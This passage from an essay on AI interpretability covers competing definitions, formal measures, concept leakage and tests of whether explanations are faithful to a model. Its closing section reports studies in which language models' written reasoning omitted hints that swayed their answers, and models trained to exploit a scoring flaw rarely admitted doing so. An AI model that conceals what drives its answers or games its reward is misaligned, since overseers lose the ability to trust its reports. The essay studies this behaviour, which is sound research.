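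The two groups, of ten and seven, add up to more than the 15 interviewees, so at least two people both tied interpretability to a model's internals and thought the words interchangeable. People can evidently have a definition in mind and not keep to it. The idea of "internals" was also loose. One interviewee gave the example of how a model's weights are updated. That is part of training, so it belongs with Lipton's algorithmic transparency and wouldn't help anyone follow a trained model's calculation.

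Dhaini and colleagues found that the researchers they interviewed used terminology less consistently than the practitioners did. The sample of 15 is too small to establish a difference between the two groups, and it may not be typical, since 14 of the 94 experts the team contacted agreed to take part and one more came through a referral. But it is enough to show that a contract or policy can't rely on specialists to agree about what "interpretable" means.

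### Official definitions

The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of its intended purpose. This puts a model's internals under explainability, whereas most of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees put them under interpretability.

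Suppose the bank's network gives an applicant a 12 per cent chance of default. A loan officer knows that default means missing repayments within two years, and that the bank refuses anyone above 10 per cent. The output is therefore interpretable in NIST's sense, even though nobody can follow how the network produced it. NIST's definition of explainability is also weaker than it may seem, because even an inaccurate surrogate counts as a representation of the network.

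The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have defined explainability in more than one way. Their 2022 standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, defines it as a property of the system, its ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. Their 2020 technical report on testing AI systems instead defines explainability as a level of understanding of how the system came up with a result, and interpretability as a level of understanding of how the underlying technology works. A bank that follows the testing report will judge interpretability by how well its engineers understand neural networks, while a bank that follows NIST will judge it by whether the loan officer knows what 12 per cent means.

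The EU's AI Act doesn't define interpretability, but it requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The deployer of such a system would be the bank, so this requirement concerns the bank's understanding. The Act deals separately with the explanations that affected people can ask for.

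Kästner and Crook point to the Act's article on human oversight, which requires that overseers properly understand a system's capacities and limitations and can spot unexpected behaviour. They argue that this takes detailed knowledge of how the trained system is organised. They may be right about unexpected behaviour, given the CLIP example. But an overseer could learn a good deal about a system's capacities and limitations from a record of how often it fails and for which applicants, so the article doesn't clearly require as much as Kästner and Crook claim.

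### One scorecard and several verdicts

Suppose the bank replaces its network with a scorecard. It has 20 questions with 20 possible answers each, and every answer earns a fixed number of points, so the card contains 400 numbers. To score an applicant, a clerk looks up the points for each of her 20 answers and adds them. One question is about her "behaviour index", a figure from a data company that won't say how it calculates it. The bank chose the points with a training method that has a single best solution. It keeps the card secret and sends refused applicants a letter listing the three answers that lost them the most points.

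| Definition | Is the scorecard interpretable? |
|---|---|
| Lipton: simulatability, judged by the size of the model | No. A person can't take in 400 numbers at once. |
| Lipton: simulatability, judged by the work for one decision | Yes. The clerk adds 20 numbers. |
| Lipton: decomposability | Not entirely. Nobody at the bank can explain the behaviour index. |
| Lipton: algorithmic transparency | Yes. Training has one best solution, and the bank can find it. |
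| Rudin: constraints from the subject | Yes, if the points respect what lenders know, for example by never rewarding missed payments. |
| Zerilli: a property of explanations | The word doesn't apply to the card. The letter is interpretable if the applicant can understand it. |
| Fleisher: understandable to a stakeholder | Largely, for the bank's analysts. No, for an applicant who never sees the card. |
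| Erasmus and colleagues: interpreting an explanation | The sum already explains the score. The letter interprets it if it makes the sum easier to understand. |
| NIST: the meaning of the output | Yes, if the staff know what a given score means for a loan. |

Some of these verdicts depend on the card itself and others on the bank's policies. If the bank stopped buying the behaviour index, the card would become decomposable, but a refused applicant still could not see it. Printing the card on the application form would make it far easier for her to understand and also show every future applicant which answers earn the most points.

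## Can interpretability be defined precisely?

Two people can agree that an interpretable model is one a person can understand and still disagree about whether a bank's scorecard is interpretable. Some computer scientists therefore want a mathematical definition. With one, the bank could compare two models without relying on anyone's impression, and researchers could prove that one kind of model is more interpretable than another, which many of them already assume.

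A definition could also guide design. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) argue that existing definitions aren't "actionable" because they don't translate into design principles. Kevin Murphy wrote in a 2023 textbook that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. Barbiero and colleagues claim only that their definition is precise enough to design from, not that it is universal.

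### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose a lending model has two inputs. The input x₁ is 1 if the applicant earns more than £30,000, and x₂ is 1 if she has missed a payment. The model outputs 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for everything else. A loan officer doesn't think in ones and zeros, so she needs a translation, in which x₁ = 1 means "good income", x₂ = 1 means "missed payment" and an output of 1 means "approve". There are then two ways to get from the model's input to a decision in words:

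```
(1, 0)  ------------- model ------------->  1
   |                                        |
translate                               translate
   |                                        |
   v                                        v
good income,  ------- officer ------->   approve
no missed payment
```

One can run the model and translate its output, or translate the input and let the officer work out the decision. The model m is interpretable to a person h, under a translation τ, if both routes give the same result for every input x:

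τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Barbiero and colleagues call this inference equivariance. The table compares the model with two officers, one who knows the rule and one who thinks only income matters.

| Input | Model, translated | Knows the rule | Looks only at income |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| (0, 1) | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| (1, 0) | approve | approve | approve |
| (1, 1) | refuse | refuse | approve |

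The model is interpretable to the officer who knows the rule, and partially interpretable to the other, who matches it on three of the four inputs. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that interpretability is a spectrum. But the share of inputs an officer gets right can differ from the share of applicants. If only one applicant in a hundred has a good income and a missed payment, the second officer is right about 99 per cent of applicants but wrong about those who will be surprised by a refusal.

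The equation has the same form as the one for causal abstraction, which Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge as an inspiration, but a person takes the place of the algorithm and nobody intervenes inside the model. An officer can therefore satisfy the equation without knowing how the model reaches its output. Barbiero and colleagues add that for full interpretability she should also be able to predict what happens when the model's parameters change, for instance if the bank lowers the income threshold to £25,000.

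They also claim that the definition captures Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's older, informal one, under which a method is interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently" predict its results. The equation captures "correctly" but not "efficiently", because it doesn't limit the officer's effort. If she may run a copy of the bank's network on a laptop, she will match the network every time. To exclude this, the definition needs a limit on time and tools, as in Lipton's simulatability.

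A surrogate adds a second source of error, because the officer can mispredict the surrogate and the surrogate can differ from the network. If the officer agrees with the surrogate on 90 per cent of inputs, and the surrogate agrees with the network on 90 per cent, the officer may agree with the network on only 80 per cent.

### Why nobody can check every input

Checking the definition takes four comparisons when there are two yes-or-no inputs. Each additional input doubles the number, so a form with 20 yes-or-no questions needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 comparisons. At one comparison a second, the officer would need about twelve days, working nonstop. The officer could check a sample instead, but agreement on the sample doesn't guarantee agreement on the remaining cases.

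Barbiero and colleagues reduce the work by introducing concepts, which are properties such as "steady income" that summarise many inputs. The output Y must depend on the inputs only through the concepts C, so that once we know the concepts, no input Xⱼ tells us anything more about the output:

I(Y; Xⱼ | C) = 0

If five yes-or-no concepts are enough, the officer needs only 2⁵ = 32 comparisons to check the step from concepts to decision.

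Dividing the model into small parts also reduces the number of comparisons. Suppose the 20 questions fall into five groups of four, each group determines one concept, and the decision depends on the five concepts. Each group then has 16 possible sets of answers, and the officer can check the whole model in 5 × 16 + 32 = 112 comparisons. Some kinds of rule need even fewer. If the bank and the officer both add a fixed number of points for each question answered "yes", they agree on every score if they agree on the form with no yeses and the 20 forms with exactly one, so 21 comparisons are enough.

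Concepts shorten the check when the first step is as simple as four questions on a form. They help less when a network extracts the concepts from an image or from years of bank statements, because the proof that they shorten the check assumes that the first step gets every concept right. Someone still has to verify that the network detects "steady income" exactly when the officer would, and that step has as many possible inputs as before. In practice, engineers train the network to agree with labelled examples, so they are again checking only a sample.

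### Matching the machine's concepts to a person's

Someone can predict a network's decisions correctly while misunderstanding its concepts. Suppose a network uses bank statements to detect missed rent payments and missed card payments, and refuses any applicant who has either. If an engineer swaps the two labels, the officer will still predict every decision, because the rule treats both alike. But the bank will tell an applicant who missed only her rent that she missed a card payment. Barbiero and colleagues discuss a case like this, which they call a reasoning shortcut, and say that choosing the right translation takes extra information.

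Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, base their definition on the match between a machine's concepts and a person's. They call a representation interpretable if the machine and a particular person can use it to communicate, which requires that a name mean the same to both. They imagine giving the person a display of the machine's variables and a set of knobs that each change one of her own concepts in the input. She turns the "debt" knob and looks for a variable that changes. If she can tell which one it is and how it will respond, she can safely call it "debt".

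The machine's variables are aligned with her concepts if each variable Mⱼ has the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(Hₖ, Nⱼ)

where Hₖ is one of her concepts and Nⱼ is random noise. This implies that Mⱼ stays put when anything other than Hₖ changes. The function μⱼ must also be monotonic on average, so that turning the knob up always moves the variable in the same direction.

An applicant's debt might be £0, £10,000, £20,000 or £30,000. A variable that takes the corresponding values 0, 1, 2 and 3 is aligned with debt. A variable that adds age to debt isn't, because it changes when either age or debt changes. A variable that takes the values 3, 0, 2 and 1 depends only on debt, but someone who sees it fall from 3 to 0 as debt rises can't predict its next value. Machine-learning researchers call variables disentangled if each depends on only one underlying factor, and often treat this as a sign of interpretability.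 The third variable meets that condition but isn't aligned with debt, so alignment is stricter. *GlanceNets* (2022) had already made this point with an earlier version of the definition.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model is designed to explain its decisions in terms people use. One part, usually a neural network, estimates a few named concepts from the input, and a simple rule then computes the decision from those estimates alone. A bank might train the first part on old loan applications that its staff have labelled "steady income" or "heavy debt". A loan officer who thinks an estimate is wrong can correct it and see whether the decision changes.

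The names can mislead even when the network predicts the labels perfectly. Suppose it gives "steady income" a value of 0.9 for applicants with steady incomes in one postcode and 0.8 for those in another. Both count as "yes", so the concept is 100 per cent accurate. But if the rule awards 100 points times the value, people in the second postcode score ten points lower, and their letters will give income as the reason. This is concept leakage, in which a concept carries information about something it isn't supposed to represent. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 would stop this leak, but a yes-or-no concept can still leak if the network makes more mistakes in one postcode than the other.

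Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network to identify the form and size of simple white shapes on a black background. Every shape was in the centre of the picture. The researchers then moved the shapes and used a second model to predict, from the network's outputs for form and size alone, whether each shape was nearer the top right corner or the bottom left. Those outputs should have contained no information about position, but the second model did better than chance. The network hadn't learned to ignore position, because position had never varied in training.

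Their measure of leakage, Λ, is the advantage that the concepts give the best possible predictor of something they shouldn't reveal:

Λ = max E[log q(Y | M)] − max E[log r(Y)]

Here Y is the corner, q is a predictor that is given the concepts M, and r is one that isn't. The researcher has to vary position independently of form and size. Otherwise large shapes might sit near one corner, and a good measure of size would seem to leak information about position.

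If the concepts carry no information about position, the leakage is zero, so variables aligned with form and size can't leak position. In the loan example, the knob test exposes the problem directly, because changing only the postcode also changes "steady income".

Barbiero and colleagues distinguish concept leakage from task leakage, in which the decision uses information from the input that bypasses the concepts. They think task leakage can be useful, because a few concepts may not be enough for accurate predictions. That may suit an engineer, but if an applicant's letter lists only the concepts, she won't learn what else counted against her.

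Alignment is also separate from faithfulness. When a post-hoc method extracts concepts from an ordinary network, alignment concerns whether those concepts match the person's, and faithfulness concerns whether they match what happens inside the network. The method could report "heavy debt" exactly as the officer understands it, even if the network does not use information about debt.

### How hard is it to answer a question about a model?

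One way to avoid the difficulty of modelling people is to leave them out. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, measure how much computation it takes to answer set questions about a model. One kind of model is more interpretable than another, with respect to a question, if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for it. (A complexity class groups problems by how fast the work grows as they get larger.)

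A rule might award 5 points for a steady job, 3 for owning a home, 2 for savings, 1 for a guarantor and 1 for being an old customer, and approve anyone with 6 or more. An applicant who says yes to everything scores 12. The smallest set of her answers that guarantees approval, whatever the others are, contains two answers, because the job alone gives only 5 points but the job and the home give 8. We can find such a set by adding the largest numbers first until the total reaches 6, and this works just as well with 500 questions.

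Another task is to fix a few answers and count how many ways of answering the rest lead to approval. Nobody knows a fast way to get the exact count for a points rule with many questions and large numbers. It is easy for a decision tree, because a program only has to add up the combinations of answers covered by each ending that results in approval. For example, an ending reached after three of 20 questions covers 2¹⁷ = 131,072 combinations.

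Barceló and colleagues compare linear classifiers like this one with multilayer neural networks and with decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. All the inputs and outputs are yes or no.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
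| What is the smallest set of features that fixes it? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of features fix it? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other features lead to a "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

We can solve problems in P quickly. If a problem is NP-complete, we can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one. For coNP-complete problems, we can quickly check a "no" answer by looking at a counterexample. Most computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones and that #P-complete counting problems are harder still.

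Questions about networks are never easier to answer than the same questions about linear classifiers or decision diagrams, which supports the common belief that networks are less interpretable. Exact counting is equally hard for networks and linear classifiers, but a program can quickly approximate the count for a linear classifier and, on standard assumptions, cannot do so for a network. Whether linear classifiers or decision diagrams are easier depends on the question. Finding the smallest set of features that fixes a decision is easier for linear classifiers, while counting is easier for diagrams. Finding the smallest set is hard even for an ordinary tree. The answers along an applicant's path through the tree always fix the decision, but a smaller set of answers might fix it too.

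*Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the approach to the question of how many features could change without changing the decision, and networks are again the hardest. Barceló and colleagues also found some evidence that depth matters. Under a further assumption about complexity classes and a limit on the size of the weights, the question about the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6.

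These results describe the worst case for whole classes of models, so the bank can't use them to determine whether its own network is interpretable. A computer may answer every question about a small network in a second. The results also don't depend on whether anyone knows what the features mean, so the smallest set can be easy to find but useless to the applicant. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a test of whether a formal measure agrees with common opinion, not as the definitive notion of interpretability.

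### Simplicity is more than one thing

Many people also think that simple models are more interpretable. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) lists this among the assumptions researchers make for convenience, and says that complexity is often a misleading proxy for interpretability. Räz argues in *ML interpretability* (2024) that "simple" means different things for different models.

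Räz asks how well a person can grasp the function that a model computes. We grasp a linear model through its formula. An extra £1,000 of debt has the same effect for every applicant, so someone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. We can't infer how a decision tree behaves for low earners from how it behaves for high earners. We grasp a tree from the top down, by seeing how it divides applicants into groups and what it predicts for each. Small trees are generally neither linear nor continuous, so Räz finds no mathematical property of the functions that explains why both kinds of model are easy to grasp.

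MARS combines features of linear models and trees. It builds a function out of straight pieces joined at chosen points, then removes pieces to balance accuracy against simplicity. It measures complexity by adding a penalty for using many variables, as in a linear model, to a penalty for splitting up the inputs, as in a tree. Someone has to choose how to weight the two penalties, and Räz says that no theory justifies one choice over another. If that's right, we can't say in general whether a linear model with ten variables is simpler than a tree with ten splits.

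An easier test for a definition is to compare a linear lending model with 3 variables to one with 300. Surely the smaller one is more interpretable. Räz agrees, because he thinks interpretability falls as the number of inputs grows, and that giving most variables no weight counteracts this. The complexity approach doesn't distinguish the two models, because it puts them in the same class. Alignment doesn't either, if all 300 variables match concepts the person has. Marconato and colleagues accept that too much information can overwhelm a reader, but they treat this as a matter of presentation. Under inference equivariance, the answer depends on the officer, who can match both models with a calculator but probably only the smaller one without it.

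### Whose concepts?

Räz sets aside how a model's variables relate to the world, so his account doesn't require the applicant to know what the variables stand for. Inference equivariance and alignment do involve a particular person, so a model can count as interpretable for one person but not for another. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis containing the word "intraepithelial", which a doctor may need but a patient won't understand.

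A familiar word can mislead more than an unfamiliar one when people use it differently. Suppose the bank's underwriters label anyone without a permanent contract as lacking a steady income. A freelance translator who has earned £3,000 every month for six years will consider her income steady. If the bank's concept bottleneck model learns the underwriters' labels perfectly, its concept of steady income will be aligned with theirs but not with hers, and she will read "no steady income" in her letter as a factual mistake.

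Marconato and colleagues note that most researchers take their labels from existing collections rather than from the people who will read the explanations. Labels from crowd-workers or language models are cheaper, but may mix several meanings of a word. Collecting labels from each reader is expensive, especially if the network's variables aren't already aligned with the concepts. With ten yes-or-no concepts, a reader can name aligned variables by changing each one once, but if the variables mix the concepts together, the reader may need as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labelled examples. Marconato and colleagues suggest training the model on general labels first, then adjusting it with a few labels from the particular reader.

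That could work for a doctor who uses the same system every day, but a bank can't do it for everyone who applies for a loan once. The bank would do better to print its definition of "steady income" in the letter, so the translator can at least see that the dispute is about her contract.

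## How can one test whether an explanation is true of the model?

Suppose the bank tells an applicant in its letter that her debt was the main reason for the refusal. She may well believe it, since lenders worry about debt, but the network might have relied on her postcode. To find out, the bank has to experiment on the network. Researchers have devised several kinds of experiment, and each depends on assumptions that can be wrong.

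### Convincing, matching and accurate explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge might read a convincing account of a defendant's reoffending score and mistake it for the system's real reasoning.

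An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers that come with highlighted words, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither people's opinions of an explanation nor human annotations of what the model should have used are evidence that the explanation is faithful. If the network wrongly relies on postcodes, an explanation that cites debt will match a loan officer's annotations better than one that correctly cites postcodes. When an explanation looks strange, people can't tell by looking whether the fault lies in the model or in the explanation method.

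They also want researchers to test models that are supposed to be interpretable by design. Sokol and Vogt (2024) disagree in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, because they think the explanations from such models are already truthful and need testing only with people. They are right about the points rule, because the sum given as the explanation is the one that produced the score. But researchers also treated attention weights, which control how much a language model draws on each word, as built-in explanations, and several studies have since cast doubt on that.

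Fidelity is easier to measure than faithfulness, because it only requires comparing a surrogate's outputs with the model's, but it is weaker evidence that an explanation is true of the model. The invented surrogate for the court's system reproduced every score in the records while adding three points for a group that the system ignored. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, stress that fidelity doesn't measure correctness, although some papers present it as if it did. They cite a proof by Anders and colleagues that for any classifier, one can build another with the same outputs on all the data and any explanation maps one chooses.

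### What researchers have checked

Nauta and colleagues reviewed papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 papers that introduced an XAI method, 33 per cent offered only anecdotal evidence for it, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. Another 58 per cent measured at least one property of the explanations, and 22 per cent included a user study, with some papers doing both. Most of the papers that took measurements covered only one or two properties, and one of the two most commonly measured was agreement with what people already believed.

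The review lists twelve properties that a good explanation might have. Five of them matter most here.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is faithful to the model. |
| Completeness | The explanation covers enough of the model's workings or outputs. |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations. |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations. |
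| Coherence | The explanation fits people's knowledge and beliefs. |

Coherence corresponds to plausibility, and fidelity measures completeness. The other seven properties are contrastivity (whether the explanation distinguishes one outcome from another), covariate complexity (whether its features make sense to people), compactness, composition, confidence, context and controllability.

Researchers can measure consistency and continuity without knowing how the network works, because they only have to compare explanations with each other. But a method that always gave "debt" as the explanation would score perfectly on both.

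An explanation can fail a continuity test and still be faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg explain, such tests assume that when a model makes similar decisions about similar inputs, its reasoning is similar too. Suppose the bank's system uses one rule for incomes up to £30,000 and another above that. Two applicants earning £29,999 and £30,001 might get the same score for different reasons, so a faithful explanation would change abruptly between them.

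Some researchers also require that two models get the same explanation if they always give the same outputs for the same inputs. This requirement suits an attribution that describes only how outputs depend on inputs, but not an explanation of the steps in between, because it assumes that such models must reason in the same way. Different steps can lead to the same output, as when a clerk finds an applicant's score either by adding up her points or by looking up the total in a table.

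### Deleting and inserting features

If debt mattered most to a decision, removing it from the input should change the output more than removing any other feature. In a single-deletion test, researchers remove one feature at a time and check whether the changes in output match the explanation's scores. In an incremental test, they remove the features in order of claimed importance and check whether the output changes faster than when they remove features in random order. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the features back.

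These tests can fail badly when features interact. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has missed a rent payment or a card payment. Let x₁ be 1 if she missed a rent payment, x₂ be 1 if she missed a card payment, and an output of 1 mean refusal. The rule is then f = "x₁ or x₂". For an applicant who missed both,

f(1, 1) = 1, f(0, 1) = 1 and f(1, 0) = 1

Deleting either feature alone changes nothing, so a single-deletion test gives both a score of zero. Yet the bank refused her entirely because of these two features, since deleting both gives f(0, 0) = 0. Shapley values measured from (0, 0) would sensibly give each feature 0.5, but that answer would fail the test.

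The result depends on the rule and on whether we delete or insert. The table compares this bank with one that refuses only people who have missed both payments.

| Change in the output for an applicant with both | Rule "x₁ or x₂" | Rule "x₁ and x₂" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one feature from (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Insert one feature into (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Delete or insert both | 1 | 1 |

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently, which underlies both heatmaps and the deletion tests people use on them. The zeros are correct if the applicant is asking whether she would have got the loan with only her rent record corrected, but wrong if she is asking whether her rent record counted against her at all. Testing pairs of features would reveal the problem here, but could miss interactions among larger groups.

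Deleting a feature also means putting something in its place. If researchers cover part of a photograph with a grey square, the network's output may change because its training data contained no grey squares, not because of what was covered. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, point out that models fitted to the same data can have similar test results but disagree about inputs unlike any in the data. Some researchers therefore fill the gap with a blurred copy or use another network to generate realistic content. Even then, the shape of the covered area can reveal what was there.

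Another remedy is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest from all the data and train a new network on what is left. Because the new network is trained without those features, their absence doesn't make the test inputs unfamiliar to it. If its accuracy is much lower than the original's, the features were important. But as Nauta and colleagues note, this tests a different network from the one we wanted to explain. In the earlier loan example, the applicant and her employer both enter her income on the form, and the two figures always match. If the bank's network uses only the applicant's figure, an explanation that identifies that figure as important is faithful. But a new network trained without it will do just as well using the employer's figure. The test shows that the applicant's figure contains no information that the employer's lacks, but it wrongly suggests that the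 original network didn't rely on it.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested explanations by changing the network instead of the input. They studied saliency maps, which are feature attributions for images, drawn as pictures that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. Some of these maps looked to them much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained network. An outline of a bird would look the same if the network had learned nothing, even though it looks like a good explanation of why the network recognised a bird.

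In their first test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. A map that explains what the network has learned should then change substantially. In their second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

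Maps based on the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which takes the gradient at a late layer instead of at the pixels. Guided backpropagation produces sharper maps by discarding negative values as the gradient passes back through the network. It failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised.

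Other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. After randomisation, people could still make out the bird in these maps, although the pattern of positive and negative values had been destroyed. The reason is easiest to see with handwritten digits on a black background. Black pixels have the value 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the weights are, and the map keeps the shape of the digit even if the network is useless. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that for some methods, numerical comparisons detected a difference that people couldn't see.

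Researchers soon disputed what the tests showed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images affected the results. If a picture contains only a digit, a good explanation of a trained network will highlight the digit, but a good explanation of a random network might too. They therefore built pictures for which the right explanation was known. In one experiment, each picture paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso when the network was trained and both objects when it was random, so the method does respond to the network, at least on some tasks.

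Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that methods also score well on these tests if their maps change a lot when the weights are randomised, and random noise changes the most. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, maps with no correlation at all get the best expected score on a common measure of similarity. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they did so well. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise suggests that randomising the weights may just add noise to the gradients.

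Binder and colleagues also explain why a faithful map shouldn't change completely. We can write a network with randomised later layers as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ stands for the early layers, which keep their trained weights, and g for the random layers on top. If φ ignores the grass in a photograph, then f ignores it too, whatever g is. A faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after. In some networks, connections also carry activations past the randomised layer, so the outputs themselves stay similar.

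When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images and measured how the output changed, guided backpropagation did clearly better than the gradient methods that had beaten it in the randomisation tests. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change in those tests, though it doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is more faithful, since covering parts of an image has its own problems. The randomisation tests establish very little beyond the fact that a map that never changes, whatever the network and the task, can't be explaining the network.

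In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to features inside language models by training sparse autoencoders on models with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well as features from trained models on the usual measures, including how easy they were to describe automatically. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely reporting a random model's scores alongside those of the trained model.

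### Planting the right answer

Yona and Greenfeld could tell which maps were correct because they had designed the tasks. Researchers can build tests with known answers in two ways. They can apply an explanation method to a model they already understand, such as the bank's points rule, and check whether the method gives the right weights. Or they can create data with a known clue and train a network on it. One team made artificial pictures of flowers that differed between classes only in colour, and checked whether explanations highlighted the coloured part.

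These tests come closest to comparing an explanation with the truth. The second kind assumes that the network learned the planted clue. Nauta and colleagues recommend checking that the network's predictions are almost perfect, but this isn't enough if the data accidentally contain another clue. If the red flowers also happened to be slightly larger, a network could classify every picture correctly from size alone, and the researchers would then mark a faithful explanation as wrong.

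The other limitation is that the network being tested usually isn't the one people want explained. A method that finds a single planted clue in a small network may not find the hundreds of weak, overlapping clues in a large one. But a method that misses a clue the network demonstrably uses is unlikely to do better on harder cases.

### Disagreement and impossibility

Different explanation methods may give the bank different reasons for the same refusal. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared popular attribution methods and found that they often differed on which features mattered most, their order, and even whether a feature counted for or against a prediction. Data scientists they interviewed said they often ran into such disagreements and had no principled way to resolve them.

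Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the earlier interest example, debt counted twice as much as the rate for small changes, but the two counted equally if the bank removed them altogether. An applicant therefore can't treat "the most important features" as a single fact that every method tries to measure.

The applicant may not learn what she wants to know even from a single method that works as designed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied methods that are complete and linear, including popular ones such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for some baseline. It is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. The paper proved that if the model can be moderately complicated,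 such scores may be no better than guessing for working out how changing a feature would change the output.

To see why, suppose debt is the only input, the baseline is a debt of £10,000, the applicant owes £16,000, and the pass mark is 40.

| Debt | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 50 | 50 |
| £15,000 | 40 | 36 |
| £16,000 | 38 | 38 |

A complete method has to attribute 38 − 50 = −12 to debt for both models. Paying off £1,000 would get the applicant the loan under model A but lower her score under model B, so she can't tell from "debt −12" whether to pay it off.

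The theorem doesn't apply to very simple models, such as the points rule, which subtracts two points for every £1,000 of debt. For the network, the bank can still find the answer by rerunning it with a debt of £15,000. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model directly once the question is clear, because this can work better than reading an attribution.

### Several circuits that pass the same tests

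Researchers often explain how a network does a task by identifying a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections, and describing what that circuit computes. To test the circuit, they can switch off the rest of the network and check whether the output stays the same.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that more than one explanation could pass such tests. They studied networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to search thoroughly. Different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Under causal abstraction, different algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

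A network can contain more than one circuit that reproduces its outputs. Suppose two separate parts, p and q, both compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, and the network outputs the larger of their results. Keeping only p reproduces every output, and so does keeping only q. If one researcher claims that p is the circuit that does the task and another claims that q is, they contradict each other, although both circuits passed the test. This is the "or" problem again, since deleting either part alone changes nothing.

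In this case, a better explanation is that the network does the calculation twice. Conflicts between algorithms are harder to resolve. One person might say that a circuit checks whether at least one input is 1 and then rules out the case where both are. Another might say that it checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first". If both descriptions fit the circuit's activations, researchers can't use the test results to choose between them. The experiments don't show how common this is in large language models, where nobody can search every circuit. But a researcher who finds one circuit that passes shouldn't assume it is the only one.

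### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is itself an output of the model, so it needs testing like any other explanation, even though it is often very plausible and seems to come from the best possible source.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions hints that influence their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a professor favours option C or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably affected it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning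 mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded them for exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit it in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the flaw in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

These experiments are good evidence that written reasoning often leaves out something that affected the answer. They don't show that the rest of the reasoning was false or played no part. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued later in 2025 that simple hints are a special case, because a model can use them without writing anything down. When METR made the hints so complicated that the model needed to work through them, its reasoning almost always revealed that it had done so. The two results are compatible. They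 suggest that a reader can rely on written reasoning more when the model couldn't have done the task without it. (The models in the Anthropic experiments date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for later ones.)

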